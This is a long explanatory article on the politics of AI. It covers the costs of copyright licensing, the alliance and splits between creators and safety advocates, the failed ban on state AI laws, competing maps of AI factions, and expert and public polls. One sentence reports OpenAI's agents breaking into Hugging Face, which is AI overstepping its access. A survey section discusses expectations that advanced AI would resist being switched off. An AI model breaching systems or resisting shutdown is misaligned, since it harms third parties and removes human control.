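Andreessen Horowitz made its forecast when there were few licensing deals to go by. There are more now, and spending on AI is much higher. In *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) adds up what five companies expect to invest this year, mostly in data centres and chips. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion and SpaceX up to $88 billion, for a total of as much as $828 billion.

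| Payment | Amount | Share of $828 billion |
|---|---|---|
| **News Corp's licence to OpenAI** | About $50 million a year | 0.006% |
| **Anthropic's settlement with authors** | $1.5 billion, once | 0.2% |
| **Ten million books for each of the five companies, at HarperCollins's price** | $83 billion a year | 10% |
| **Andreessen Horowitz's forecast, taken as $20–200 billion** | $20–200 billion a year | 2–24% |

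The first figure comes from the Wall Street Journal, which reported in 2024 that the deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years. The third is based on HarperCollins's deal, which paid $5,000 per book for a three-year licence, with half going to the author. This third figure is probably too high, because HarperCollins chose which books to offer, and a collection of ten million would include many that few people want.

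The firm's forecast of tens of billions was reasonable, but its conclusion doesn't follow. The largest training runs are growing about fourfold a year, so having to spend 10% less on chips would set a company back about four weeks, and a 24% cut would set it back about ten. If America's lead over China is six to twelve months at most, as Dario Amodei thinks, a ten-week delay would matter, but it wouldn't end the race.

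These estimates are rough. The five companies don't include OpenAI and Anthropic, which build many of the best models. The five also have less money to spare than they used to. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that all of them except Microsoft invested more in the third quarter than their operations brought in.

The forecast about "potential" liability has already proved wrong. Authors and artists were suing AI companies before Andreessen Horowitz wrote its comments, and investment has still boomed. An accelerationist could answer that investors kept spending because they expected the companies to win. That may be true, but it would still mean the firm was wrong to think the threat of liability was enough to hold AI back.

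The U.S. Department of Justice is more cautious than the investors. In a footnote to its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed in the OpenAI cases, it takes no position on whether a licensing system would be feasible. The department claims only that compulsory payment would "at least hamper innovation" and put American companies at a disadvantage.

### Finding the owners

Andreessen Horowitz also worried about the administrative work of paying people. It pointed out that the American system for licensing music online already struggles to match royalties to songwriters, though it handles only about 25 million songs, while AI models also learn from customer reviews and social media posts. TechNet (2023), a technology trade group, likewise told the Copyright Office that any compulsory licence would run into "intractable economic and administrative problems".

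Books have turned out to be easier. By the time a judge approved Anthropic's settlement, authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the books it covers, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). But these claims were for payments of $3,000, and far fewer people would file one for $3.

A law could require companies to license books, music, news and professional pictures, while leaving ordinary web pages free to use unless their owners objected. Deals with large rights owners cover many of the works whose owners are complaining, though Andreessen Horowitz called such deals "irrelevant" because they cover so little of the text a model needs.

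### Who could afford to pay

The argument about start-ups is stronger, because many of them train smaller models for particular jobs. A company that spends $1 million on training a model to summarise medical notes could never afford to license the same works as Google. Licence fees would not be the main barrier to small companies building leading models, which already cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

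Fees based on revenue would help, and American radio stations already pay for the songs they play largely this way. Such fees wouldn't work for a university or a volunteer group that gives its model away, because the model earns no revenue, so lawmakers would need to exempt these groups or charge them a small flat fee. Lawmakers would also need to stop large companies from buying exclusive rights. If one company could make itself the only legal buyer of a major publisher's books, licensing would protect it from competition.

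Damages are a bigger danger to a start-up than fees, because a company can plan for a fee. At the legal maximum of $150,000 a work, a start-up that wilfully copied 1,000 books could owe $150 million. In October 2025 the Chamber of Progress, an advocacy group funded by large technology companies, asked Trump to have the government argue against "heavily compounded" damages and large class actions in AI cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Group Urges Trump to Intervene in AI Copyright Suits* (2025). Lower damages for small companies would be a sensible compromise. Weakening class actions would hurt creators far more, since few novelists can afford to sue Google on their own.

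### Whether China would win

Lehane compares Chinese companies that have all the data with American companies that have lost access to it. But a company that needs a licence can buy one, so it would lose access to a work only if the owner refused to sell. Most creators' organisations want owners to have the right to refuse. One songwriter's refusal would hardly matter, but if all the big scientific publishers refused, American models might become noticeably worse at chemistry, and the argument about China would be much more convincing.

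Trump's claim that China isn't paying is probably close to the truth in practice, though Chinese rules from 2023 require developers to respect intellectual property in their training data. Lehane also argues, fairly, that American restrictions would do little for creators if Chinese companies used their work anyway. An American novelist gains little from such restrictions if a Chinese model floods the market with imitations of her books. The United States could reduce the problem by applying the same rule to every model sold there, as the European Union is trying to do, although people could still download a Chinese model and run it themselves.

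If national security did require training on unlicensed work, the government would have a way to allow it. Under a law known as section 1498, a company can use copyrighted work without the owner's permission if it is acting for the government and has the government's authorisation. The owner can't sue the company but can claim compensation from the government. A military model could therefore be trained on any copyrighted book while the authors still got paid. The U.S. Department of Justice mentions this law in its statement only to make clear that it isn't claiming the government authorised anything OpenAI did.

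Other parts of the government have been friendlier to licensing. In its draft report of May 2025, the Copyright Office described a developing market for voluntary licences and suggested that copyright owners might license collectively where gaps remained. Soon afterwards, the Trump administration tried to remove the office's head, Shira Perlmutter. In June 2026 the Supreme Court let her stay while her case continues, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* (2026).

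The law professor Matthew Sag (2025) told the White House in *Copyright and the AI Action Plan* that the government "must be ready to act" if judges reject fair use for AI training. Congress could act, but it would then have to decide openly whether creators should get anything in return.

### What creators share with safety advocates

Creators and safety advocates both think AI companies have too much freedom, and they have sometimes campaigned together. In September 2024, more than 125 people from the entertainment industry, including J.J. Abrams and Mark Hamill, urged California's governor to sign SB 1047, a bill that dealt with catastrophes, such as someone using AI to attack a power grid, and not with copyright. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, also supported the bill, but the governor vetoed it.

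Some creators have also signed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a conditional ban on developing it. They include the actors Joseph Gordon-Levitt and Stephen Fry and the musicians will.i.am and Grimes. Fry wrote that superintelligence would be a power that people could neither understand nor control, which is the safety camp's usual argument. But Gordon-Levitt wrote that people want AI tools that cure diseases and don't want technology companies to "turn us all into slop junkies". His complaint is mostly about the products companies already sell.

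Creators and safety researchers both want companies to disclose what they train on. Before creators can ask for payment or sue, they need to know whether a company used their work. Safety researchers want to know, for example, whether a model learned from detailed papers on dangerous viruses, or whether it had already seen the questions in a safety test. A California law has required developers to publish a summary of their training data since January 2026, and the European Union requires one too.

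A summary of training data may satisfy neither creators nor safety researchers. A novelist can't tell from "books from the internet" whether hers is included. A full list of titles would help her but would reveal little about how a company filtered out dangerous material. Some safety researchers might want part of the list kept secret, because it would show people where to find that material.

Adam Schiff has taken up both causes. In 2024, as a member of the House, he proposed requiring companies to list the copyrighted works in their training data before releasing a model. He now backs the MONITOR Act.

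### Where they part

A model can meet all of the creators' demands and still be dangerous. For example, academic publishers have sold AI companies access to their journals, and a model trained on licensed virology papers would contain as much information about making a virus more infectious as one trained on pirated copies. A model trained on a million pirated books can also be harmless.

Anthropic's history suggests that a company can worry about AI causing human extinction without being careful about copyright. People who left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021, largely because they were worried about safety. The company then downloaded millions of pirated books. A lawyer for the authors told the Associated Press that its $1.5 billion payment was "the largest known copyright recovery in history".

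A pause wouldn't do much for creators either. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would let people keep using safe existing models, many of which companies trained on unlicensed work. Illustrators would keep losing clients to these models throughout the pause. A pause might even make it harder to replace those models with licensed ones, because that would require new training runs.

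Licensing could also turn some creators against a pause. If a publisher earned 2% of an AI company's revenue, it would lose money whenever the company had to delay a product. News organisations and record labels that depend on such payments might lobby for faster AI.

The figures above suggest that copyright would slow the companies down by only a few weeks, although some safety advocates may hope for more. Copyright would also do little to slow reinforcement learning, which needs far fewer books.

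### Whether extinction gets too much attention

Many people who defend workers and artists think the safety camp has made their job harder. An illustrator who has just lost half her income may well wonder why governments hold summits about machines that don't exist yet. When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in March 2023, Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that regulators should deal with harms that companies were already causing, listing "worker exploitation and massive data theft" first.

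Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, use the term "distraction argument" for the complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. They divided the researchers they studied into a safety camp and an ethics camp, which works on problems such as bias and accountability. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp.

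However, their count of papers gives the distraction argument little support. Of 6,442 papers at major conferences between 2020 and 2025, 2,874 were purely about safety and 2,959 purely about ethics. Safety research had not crowded out ethics research in publications, though funding could be split differently.

In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported on experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophes, but it didn't make them less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation.

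Legislators don't have time to address every public worry, so the complaint that attention to extreme risks crowds out other concerns may still be right about them. The 2023 Bletchley Park summit, for instance, was mainly about extreme risks, and trade unions protested that it had left out workers. But in the biggest fight over American AI law so far, fears about catastrophe and fears about livelihoods reinforced each other.

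### The vote on state AI laws

In his letter, Lehane asked the federal government not only for fair use but also to protect AI companies from state laws. He counted 781 AI bills that state legislators had already introduced that year. His request was a problem for both creators and safety advocates, because Congress had passed very little on AI and both groups were winning in the states.

On 22 May 2025, the House of Representatives passed Trump's tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. One provision would have barred states for ten years from enforcing almost any law regulating AI, without creating federal rules to replace those laws.

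Republicans put the ban in a budget bill because such a bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where most others need 60 votes out of 100. But everything in a budget bill has to affect federal spending or revenue. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, therefore tied the ban to funding by requiring states to stop enforcing their AI laws if they wanted a share of $500 million for AI infrastructure. Opponents warned that the wording might also threaten the states' share of a $42 billion programme for broadband.

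Supporters of the ban on state AI laws argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies down and help China. The opposition was unusually broad. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected, as did 260 state legislators and 17 Republican governors, who defended states' right to make their own laws. Children's groups worried about chatbots and sexual deepfakes. Safety advocates feared the ban would block bills such as New York's RAISE Act, which the state's legislature passed that June. Amodei called the ban "far too blunt an instrument" for a technology that was changing so fast. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill in the House, said she hadn't known the ban was in it and would have voted no.

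Musicians had a particular reason to object to a ban on enforcing state AI laws, because it could have made Tennessee's ELVIS Act useless within a year or so of the act taking effect. The act, passed in 2024 after the Nashville music industry campaigned for it, was the first state law to protect people's voices from AI imitation.

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, opposed the ban at first. On 29 June she agreed to a compromise with Cruz. The ban would last five years, and states could keep laws on children's safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses, but only if those laws didn't place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. A company that Tennessee sued for copying a singer's voice could have argued that the ELVIS Act was such a burden, and critics said the exception was close to worthless.

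Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day. She said the provision could let big technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives", and that Congress should pass its own protections before it blocked the states'. She then proposed removing the ban altogether. Early on 1 July, the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against.

The ban was more popular than the result suggests. Two days earlier it had seemed likely to pass, and Cruz himself voted to remove it because without Blackburn he no longer had the votes to save it. Musicians didn't defeat the ban alone, but Blackburn, the senator who did defeat it, had spent years working on their behalf, and the compromise collapsed partly because of the loophole in the protection for voices.

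### What came after the vote

Three weeks later, Trump returned to the subject in a speech, attacking state AI rules and saying that paying for training data was "not doable", according to a Politico report quoted in *Trump derides copyright and state rules in AI Action Plan launch* (Currier, 2025). His AI Action Plan, released the same day, told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding.

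Republican leaders then tried to put a ban into the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. They gave up in early December 2025 after many of the same people objected. On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order that set up the task force to challenge state laws in court. It also revived Cruz's method by threatening to withhold some broadband money from states with AI laws that the administration considered too burdensome. The order called for a federal law that would override such rules but spare state protections for children. It didn't mention performers' voices.

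The White House's policy framework of March 2026 again asked Congress to override state laws, but this time it included proposals to help creators. It recommended federal protection against unauthorised digital copies of people. It also suggested that Congress consider ways for rights holders to license their work collectively, without deciding when companies would need a licence, as the U.S. Department of Justice notes. This would have given creators a way to negotiate but left companies with little reason to do so.

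Blackburn offered creators much more that month. Her draft bill combined a single national standard with a federal right over voice and likeness, and stated that training on copyrighted work without permission is not fair use. The draft shows how the alliance between creators and safety advocates could break. A federal law that protected singers and novelists but overrode the RAISE Act might satisfy creators and alarm safety advocates. A law with strict safety tests and nothing on copyright would satisfy safety advocates but alarm creators.

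Congress had still not overridden the states by December 2026.

### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models divide the camps in another way. Accelerationists mostly like them because they let small companies build on powerful AI without depending on a few large firms. Andreessen Horowitz warned that licensing would help companies with "the greatest incentive to keep AI models closed off to competition". Many safety advocates oppose releasing the weights of the most capable models, because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall a model once people have copied it.

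Creators have the same problem with recalling released models. The Polish illustrator Greg Rutkowski became one of the most imitated artists on Stable Diffusion. When Stability AI released a version that was worse at copying his style, users trained a small add-on that restored the ability and shared it online. A court order to change the model on a company's own servers would do little about thousands of copies on other people's computers.

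The camps usually take these positions on the main policies:

| Policy | Pause advocates | Accelerationists | Creators |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Duty to license training data** | Often no position | Oppose | Support, usually with a right to refuse |
| **Disclosure of training data** | Support, to help check for dangers | Oppose if compulsory | Support, preferably work by work |
| **Pause on frontier training** | Support | Oppose | Often no position, though some support a ban on superintelligence |
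| **Federal override of state AI laws** | Oppose, unless the federal rules are at least as strict | Support | Oppose, unless federal law protects their work and voices |
| **Open-weight release** | Oppose for the most capable models | Mostly support | Oppose if the model learned from unlicensed work |

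## How well people's views fit the camps

The camps describe the positions of campaigners, and most people have never joined a campaign about AI. They describe real clusters of opinion only if knowing one of a person's views makes it easy to guess the others. For instance, people who fear extinction would nearly always want a pause, and people who want artists paid would tend to agree with one another about superintelligence. Specialists' views cluster in this way to a limited extent, but there is little sign that the public's do.

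### How many sides there are

Writers who have mapped the AI debate disagree about how many sides it has. NBC Chicago described two, e/acc and the "decels". In a 2023 essay on the blog Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders described three. Their "doomsayers" fear extinction, their "reformers" work on present harms such as racist policing, and their "warriors" talk about China, terrorists and national security.

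Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized, it's worse than that* (2023) counted "at least three extremes". Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging app Signal and fiercely criticizes the big technology companies, represents one of them. *AI Triad Dialogue Across Differences*, from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, lists accelerationists, "safetyists" and skeptics.

| Map | Factions | Where AI ethics researchers would go |
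|---|---|---|
| **Schneier on Security** | Doomsayers, reformers, warriors | Reformers |
| **Fortune** | People trying to prevent doomsday, Andreessen, Whittaker | With Whittaker |
| **Berkman Klein Center** | Accelerationists, safetyists, skeptics | Skeptics |
| **eNCA** | Doomers, boosters, a cautious middle | Nowhere |

The maps differ mostly because they sort people by different questions. AFP's guide, which eNCA published in September 2026, sorts them by how fast they think AI should develop, so a researcher who studies biased welfare software has no place in it. Schneier and Sanders sort people by the danger they talk about. They put Sam Altman among the warriors because in 2023 he was asking for rules against criminals and terrorists. The same group included the investor Reid Hoffman, who wanted to speed AI up. Three years later, AFP placed Altman's company in the cautious middle.

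An author's sympathies matter too. Schneier and Sanders say they agree with the reformers, and they give that camp the kindest name. They count Timnit Gebru as a reformer, but *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public* calls her a "pragmatist" and groups her with people worried about AI and power.

None of these maps includes creators as a faction. The division into pause advocates, accelerationists and creators covers novelists but leaves out Gebru.

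### The case against sorting people

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, argue against sorting people into two camps at all. They first published the paper in 2023, after the open letter calling for a pause had set researchers in AI ethics and AI safety against each other. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. People disagree about many separate things, such as whether anyone can measure intelligence, whether open models are dangerous and whether AI companies have too much power.
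2. The answers go together only loosely, so any two labels will misdescribe a lot of people.
3. Once people sort themselves into opposing groups, they stereotype each other and conflicts get worse, as happened over climate change and Covid.
4. So people should stop talking as though there were two sides, and should say so publicly when they agree with a supposed opponent.

They name ten other groups, from e/acc and d/acc to regulators and libertarians, and add "many others". This is more accurate than a list of three but hard to use, because a journalist with 800 words can't describe twelve factions and a legislator mostly needs to know who will support a bill.

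The evidence since then is mixed. Ethics and safety researchers seem to overlap more in the subjects they study than in the people they work with. Roytburg and Miller found that they mostly write papers with their own side, and that just 5% of the papers studied account for more than 85% of the links between the two fields. But 51% of authors with at least two papers had published work that touched on both. The researchers classified papers by keywords, so a safety paper that mentions fairness once could count as touching on both.

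### AI ethics against AI safety

Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team until 2020, when she lost her job in a dispute over a paper about the risks of ever-larger language models. Google said she had resigned. Researchers like her study harms that people already suffer, such as software that ranks women's CVs lower, or the traumatic, low-paid work that contractors in Kenya did for OpenAI.

Ethics researchers complain that talk of extinction distracts from such harms, and Bristow and colleagues collected their other objections. Ethics researchers object that safety advocates put probabilities on catastrophes without evidence. They also suspect that well-off people worry about extinction because it is one of the few AI harms that would affect them. And they think talk of extinction helps AI companies, because it makes their products sound powerful and may distract regulators from issues such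 as copyright.

Safety advocates reply that they get insults instead of arguments. Some critics, for example, have dismissed language models as "spicy autocorrect" without considering what autonomous systems built on them might do. Safety advocates also say that working only on bias is futile if AI is going to escape human control. Roytburg and Miller describe a more practical complaint from engineers, that calls for "justice" often don't tell them what to change in a model.

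Bristow and her co-authors trace much of this to one factual disagreement, about how likely people are to build AI they can't control. Suppose a foundation spends $100 million on preventing that. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million will think the money is being taken from people whom a faulty program has refused benefits, while someone who puts it at one in ten will think the sum absurdly small. They can disagree this way without either of them being callous or foolish.

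Better evidence about the risk might not end the disagreement between ethics researchers and safety advocates, because they also differ in their values. Ethics researchers tend to give priority to the worst-off, while safety advocates tend to count everyone equally, including people not yet born.

The line between present and future harms has also become harder to draw. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a safety advocate could see an early loss of control, and an ethics researcher could see a careless company harming someone else. Both would want OpenAI to report it. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas had already written that problems of control might do serious harm within a decade.

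Gebru agrees with pause advocates that AI companies need restraining, but she rejects their reasons. She is closer to the creators, and in 2023 she and several co-authors, including artists, published a paper on the harm image generators do to artists.

### Two views among AI experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested whether experts' opinions form clusters. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 took part. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

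Respondents' beliefs tended to fall into two clusters. Some saw AI as a "controllable tool". They thought that catastrophic risks "are generally overstated", that future AIs will have no goals of their own, and that people can always turn off a system that behaves badly. Others saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent". They expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

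These beliefs were also linked to views about how soon to build advanced AI. Field asked when people should build AI that is better at science than the best human scientists. Those who said "soon" rated the statement about turning AI off 3.4 on average, while those who said "never" rated it 1.8. This supports the idea that disagreement about control underlies much of the other disagreement about AI.

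However, the clusters are loose. Field counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Many people also held beliefs from both clusters. 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both.

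Field suspects that many sceptics haven't encountered the arguments. Of his respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. The term is the usual name for Yudkowsky and Soares's point about why a capable system would resist being switched off. Respondents who knew such terms were more worried, but this may be because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Field also gave each respondent one of four short passages to read, three of them warnings about technology, and their opinions barely changed. That counts somewhat against his explanation, although people can learn only a little from a few minutes' reading.

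The ERA Fellowship, a Cambridge programme for research on AI risks, paid for the survey, and most of the ten or so safety researchers surveyed came from the fellowship. Field didn't ask about copyright, so his results can't show whether creators' concerns belong to either cluster.

### AI company staff and everyone else

The public differs from people inside AI companies more than the companies' own disputes might suggest. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked mostly the same questions of American adults and staff at Anthropic, which published the survey. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that they surveyed 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff in August 2026.

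The two groups had similar opinions of what AI could do at the time, but very different expectations:

| By 2030 | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| **AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery** | 39% | 91% |
| **AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work** | 5% (of workers) | Over 50% |

Among both Anthropic staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The staff expect far more of AI, but they seem to have much the same view of how it affects jobs. They may know something the public doesn't because they have seen unreleased models, but people who expect a lot from AI are also more likely to take a job at Anthropic.

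Experts are also more optimistic about AI than the public. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites Pew Research Center figures showing that 73% of AI experts but only 23% of the public were positive about AI's effect on jobs. For medical care, the figures were 84% and 44%.

Pause advocates and accelerationists mostly share the insiders' expectation of enormous change but disagree about whether it will be good. Many Americans expect less change than either camp and don't much like what they expect. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports a survey of more than 7,300 adults by Axios and the polling company CivicScience. Respondents' attitude to AI scored 42 out of 100, and they expected AI to help the economy grow without creating jobs. Quinnipiac University's poll *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans were using AI more while thinking worse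 of it.

People often have both hopes and fears about AI. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question its users in 159 countries and concluded that hope and alarm tended to coexist within each person instead of dividing people into camps. A lawyer in Israel said AI saved him time reviewing contracts, but he feared losing the ability to read for himself. The study left out people who refuse to use AI. But in a broader survey of nearly 52,000 Americans (Anthropic, 2026), 48% put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI, and 64% feared job losses.

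### What polls say about speed and payment

Most Americans say in polls that they want AI to develop more slowly or carefully, regardless of who funds the poll. The main results are in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) and Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

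| Poll | Who paid | For caution | For speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Axios Harris, May 2025** | Axios and the Harris Poll | 77%: build AI slowly and get it right, even if breakthroughs come later | 23%: build it quickly, even with mistakes |
| **Future of Life Institute, October 2025** | The institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence | 64%: an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 5%: develop it "as quickly as possible" |
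| **Fox News, December 2025** | Fox News | 8 in 10 voters: a careful approach, to manage risks | 2 in 10: rapid progress, to stay ahead of countries like China |
| **Economist/YouGov, May 2026** | The Economist | 71%: AI is moving too fast | Not reported |

Support for speed ranges from 5% to 23%, depending largely on the wording. Few people say they want anything built "as quickly as possible", and few choose an option that includes mistakes. The Fox question is fairer to accelerationists because it includes their best-known reason for speed, but respondents still preferred the alternative by four to one.

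These findings don't show that most Americans are pause advocates. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want a six-week delay or a permanent ban. None of the options in the table mentions patients who would wait longer for a cure if development slowed. The Future of Life Institute's own *FLI Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) found that majorities thought the benefits of advanced AI were a good reason to develop it and that the risks were a good reason not to. The voters Fox polled also agreed very little about who should regulate AI.

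The evidence on paying creators comes from sponsors with more of a stake in the issue. The AI Policy Institute, which found 74% in favour of paying rights holders, campaigns for stricter rules. Deezer, a music streaming service, paid for a 2025 Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, in which 65% said companies should not be allowed to train AI on copyrighted material. People might answer differently if paying authors made their chatbot more expensive.

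These polls report only totals, so they can't show whether the same people want slower AI and payment for artists. But if the 71% who think AI is moving too fast and the 74% who want rights holders paid came from the same population, at least 45% of that population would have to hold both views. Many of these people presumably also hope that AI will cure cancer.

Bristow and her colleagues worried that party politics would take over the debate. So far that has happened more among donors than among voters, because voters across parties are uneasy about the pace of AI.

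### The votes on data centres

In November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count that Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

These votes are weak evidence about superintelligence, although they are better than a poll in one way, because they are real decisions. The opponents talked about electricity bills, water and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. The same objections would apply to a data centre that wasn't used for AI. The towns were also not a random sample, because a measure is most likely to reach the ballot where people are already angry.

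A local ban on data centres would do little to slow AI if the company could build in the next county, so an accelerationist who disliked the noise could vote for the ban without contradicting their views. A better test of whether voters want to slow AI would be to ask them about a data centre a thousand miles away.

National opinion about local data centres is less lopsided than the results in those towns. YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026), another poll for The Economist, found that 60% of Americans would oppose a data centre in their community and 24% would support it. Majorities of both parties were opposed, with 64% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans against. This is therefore one of the few AI issues on which an ordinary voter in either party is likely to agree with a campaigner, though not necessarily for the same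 reasons.

### The populists

The anger about data centres fits a group that the three camps leave out. The journalist Jasmine Sun, whom Qureshi interviewed in June 2026, calls its members "AI populists". They see AI as the latest way for corporate elites to gain power at everybody else's expense. Most of them protest or vote, but a few people have turned to violence. One person threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and another shot at the home of a politician who had supported a data centre.

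Populists come from both parties. Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, has called for a halt to building data centres. Steve Bannon, who helped run Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, is the best-known on the right. He attacks technology billionaires on his programme *War Room*, which has its own editor for transhumanism, and he signed the Statement on Superintelligence. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, notes that Bannon and the left-wing senator Elizabeth Warren ended up on the same side of an AI bill. (Justen works for a journalism centre whose funder also gives heavily to AI safety, as he discloses.)

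Bannon's demand is close to that of pause advocates, but he would probably be an awkward ally for them. He has spent years attacking global institutions, and the treaties that pause advocates propose would need inspectors from such an institution.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, shares views with both creators and safety advocates. In 2025 he and a Democrat, Richard Blumenthal, proposed letting people sue companies that train AI on their copyrighted work without consent. Two months later they proposed compulsory government testing of advanced AI. Hawley's position is consistent, because he opposes big technology companies on both subjects, but it doesn't clearly belong to either camp.

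### Musk, Amodei and Buterin

Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause and built frontier AI within the same year. Semafor noted that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not sign. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* reported a suspicion that Musk wanted time for his own laboratory to catch up. This was plausible, because the pause would have allowed a new company to spend all six months catching up with GPT-4.

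Musk's concern about AI seems at least partly sincere. He backed OpenAI in 2015 partly because he feared Google would control AI, and in 2024 he supported California's SB 1047, which would have applied to his own company. He may believe that AI is dangerous and that he should be the one to build it. He fits with the safety advocates if judged by his warnings but with the accelerationists if judged by his spending.

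AFP's guide presents Dario Amodei as the leading doomer inside the industry and adds that critics call him a hypocrite for building the technology he warns about. He does share the doomers' fear of losing control of AI. But he rejects a pause, and in 2024 he wrote, with the optimism of an accelerationist, that AI might fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten. The charge of hypocrisy depends on what he believes would happen if Anthropic stopped. If less careful companies would take its place, as he thinks, then building AI is compatible with fearing it, though as the head of Anthropic he has a strong interest in believing this.

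Vitalik Buterin calls himself a techno-optimist, but he would let the world switch off most of its computing power in an emergency. Sorting people by how fast they want technology to develop would put him in different camps depending on the technology, since he wants faster vaccines and more caution about superintelligence. In 2021, two years before he answered Andreessen's manifesto, he also gave cryptocurrency then valued at about $665 million to the Future of Life Institute, which later organised the pause letter.
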